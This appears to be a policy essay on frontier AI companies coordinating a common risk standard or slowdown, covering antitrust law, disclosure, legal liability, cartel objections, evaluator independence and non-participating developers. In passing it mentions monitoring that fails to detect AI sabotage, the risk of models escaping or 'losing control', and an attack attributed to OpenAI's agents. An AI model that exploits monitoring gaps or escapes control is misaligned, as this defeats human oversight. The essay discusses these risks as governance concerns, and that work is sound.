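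Woodward said the administration was considering an update to its guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks. Under the original 2014 guidance, companies that exchanged technical details of threats were unlikely to face antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the 2014 guidance as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but not for decisions about release dates or the pace of development.

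A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to challenge the plan. Such letters and guidance bind only the agencies. They may persuade a court, but they can't stop a state or a group of customers from suing. Only Congress can create an exemption that prevents those lawsuits.

Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption from antitrust law, though many wanted guidance. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications".

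Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when a model crosses a specified threshold. This would largely remove the antitrust problem without an exemption, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Antitrust guidance would probably be enough for common tests and a common measure of risk, but a binding agreement to slow down would need legislation, which is much harder to get.

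### Secrets, lawsuits and share prices

To check a risk estimate, an outsider needs to know how a company trains and monitors its models, and competitors would like to know the same things. If the company also published the kinds of sabotage its monitoring fails to detect, attackers could exploit the gaps, and future models might learn about them from their training data.

Cotra wants companies to publish far more evidence, but notes that they have tried a private programme for sharing it, which proved very difficult. It seems best for evaluators to see the full evidence and for the public to see the method, the result and a description of anything missing. The company should not be the only one to decide what to leave out.

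Lawsuits give companies a different reason to be vague about risk. If a developer publishes a 0.1% estimate of the risk of losing control and an accident follows, plaintiffs will argue that the figure misled them. If the estimate was 5%, they will argue that the developer knew the danger and went ahead anyway. Both arguments would be harder to make against a developer that had called the risk "low".

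Regulators are already using companies' public commitments. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on assurances the company gave about its tests. The FTC is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). On 3 December the Justice Department issued a memo on how it expects companies to control their AI. The memo cites the voluntary White House accord, according to Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026). Prosecutors may therefore use the accord to judge companies that signed it because it carried no legal penalty.

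This puts useful pressure on companies to keep their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less. Congress could reduce the problem by requiring every large developer to publish an estimate and protecting estimates made in good faith. US securities law already protects many financial forecasts from shareholder lawsuits if the company labels them as forecasts and warns what could go wrong. The protection for estimates shouldn't cover a developer that hid contrary evidence.

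Share prices are a further deterrent. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for stock market listings in 2026 at valuations of $1 trillion or more. If an alarming figure lowered the value of a $1 trillion company by 1%, its shareholders would lose $10 billion, which is 10,000 times the largest fine for a single violation of California's AI law. Holland & Knight says directors must also consider their duties to shareholders before joining a pacing agreement.

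Listing on the stock market can also force a company to disclose information. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing for its listing that it had met its own threshold for automated research. A misleading statement there could have exposed it to lawsuits from investors. A rule requiring every developer to publish at the same time, using the same definitions, would also help, because no company would be the only one reporting a frightening number.

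### Would the standard create a cartel?

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that slowing down would let the leading companies spend less on training without fear of "being overtaken by hungrier competitors", while new rules kept smaller companies out. It compares the plan to price-fixing by 19th-century railways. The railways lobbied for rates to be published, which exposed any cartel member that offered secret discounts. On this view, evaluators who verify that everyone has slowed down would help AI companies in the same way, by exposing any that had not.

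This is a serious objection, because a safety agreement can work in the same way as a cartel. Both let a company hold back without losing ground to its rivals, and both need a way to catch companies that cheat. The problem remains even if executives are sincere. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute said he thinks many of the industry's views on safety "are very genuinely held", but that cheaper competitors have left the companies vulnerable.

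The charge of collusion is much weaker against a shared measure of risk. A cartel gains by restricting supply or raising prices, and publishing the probability of an escape does neither. Publishing future release dates or training budgets could help companies coordinate, so a standard should leave them out.

A measure could still favour the companies that designed it. AI Central points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a rival's model passes it. For example, a test might require expensive monitoring software that only the largest developers own. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

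The leading companies have been discussing who should write a common standard. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were considering an industry body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from a July essay by Hassabis, who modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a government agency. In Hassabis's version, the body could eventually coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe.

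Musk has suggested that competitors review one another's models before release, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Rivals have the necessary skills and little reason to be lenient. But they would see a product before it went on sale, and might exaggerate its faults to delay its release.

An industry body would be easier to trust if the companies held only a minority of the votes and a government agency had to approve its rules. The body could publish draft tests for comment so that smaller developers could object to unnecessary costs. The companies would still have to supply much of the expertise, because few people outside them have worked with the most capable models.

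### Can the evaluators be independent?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can police itself. He rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

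Karpf is also concerned about pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thinks an evaluator who has the same skills, sits in the same office and earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. He expects that if evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, the money will come from people deeply invested in the company. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

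The American Conservative says that METR gets part of its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy, though METR says it takes no money from AI companies. One of the foundation's founders, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister. The magazine also says that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

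Karnofsky's job and marriage are public record, but the claims about the grant and the Accenture contract come from the magazine. If both claims are right, they describe different kinds of conflict. The foundation grant might make METR reluctant to offend people close to Anthropic, but it would not make Anthropic a paying client of METR. Accenture would receive an average of $200 million a year from the company it was evaluating, which is much closer to Arthur Andersen's position.

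METR's criticism of the argument in Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence that it is not a captured evaluator. METR can also publish findings that Anthropic dislikes, but Gyges is right that this depends on Anthropic's consent.

The doubts aren't limited to METR. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) assessed the whole industry and concluded that external reviews were "far from independent".

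Karpf and Amodei disagree less about enforcement than the bank comparison suggests, because Amodei has asked governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company. Karpf's deeper complaint is that Anthropic supports only regulation that helps Anthropic. Amodei answers that he called in June, when few people agreed, for the government to have the power to block models, and that his company argued for a stronger version of California's law than the one that passed. But a leaked Anthropic draft bill would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei has conceded that the company could have handled this better.

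Money need not be the main difficulty. Paying 200 evaluators $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, less than half of what Accenture reportedly gets. Pooled funding and assignments from a regulator's list would prevent companies from punishing a critical evaluator by hiring someone else. Making evaluators wait before joining a company they had assessed would reduce the temptation to please it, though it might also make the job harder to fill.

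### Companies outside the agreement

Companies that already have safety policies are the most likely to adopt a standard. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. They include firms from South Korea, Canada and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China.

A demanding standard would be harder for smaller firms to afford. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that large developers can pay for the lawyers and compliance teams that mandatory audits require. A standard could exempt developers below a certain level of computing power or research spending, as Anthropic's proposal does. That would protect most start-ups, but the threshold would need regular review as training became cheaper.

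Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into a common standard because their developers can't withdraw them after release or monitor what every user does with them. thezvi thinks such a model presumably can't meet Anthropic's proposed industry standard for biological weapons, which relies on protecting the model from theft and monitoring how people use it. A standard that relied on central monitoring would in effect ban the most capable open models.

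That would have downsides for safety too. The American Conservative reports that Hugging Face used GLM, an open Chinese model, to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents because the safeguards on Anthropic's models blocked its questions about hacking.

China's response to pacing has been hostile. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and complained that the plan would exclude China from AI governance. This suspicion is easy to understand, because Amodei supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, partly so that democracies can negotiate from strength, and Anthropic refuses to sell its services to Chinese-controlled companies.

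How much a common standard would reduce the American companies' lead depends on what it requires. Mozilla estimated in September that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the American companies delayed three successive models by six weeks each and everyone else kept their pace, the lead would be gone. Followers that learn by copying the leaders might slow down too, but nobody knows by how much. A standard for measuring risk would cause far less delay, since companies can do much of the work while they train and test their models.

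A standard adopted by only a few leading developers could still reduce total risk considerably. Suppose five developers each have a 1% annual chance of losing control, and three of them cut theirs to 0.2%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of the five loses control falls from 4.9% to 2.6%. The benefit would be greater if the three leaders' models were the most dangerous to begin with, and smaller if the other two caught up and took more risks.

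Outsiders could also use the standard without a developer's permission. If the tests were public, or an independent laboratory held them, researchers could run them on any model they could download, including models from Chinese developers that had refused to take part. They would learn nothing about how those companies used their models internally, and the results would come too late to stop a release. But customers and governments could compare the models with those of companies that had signed up.
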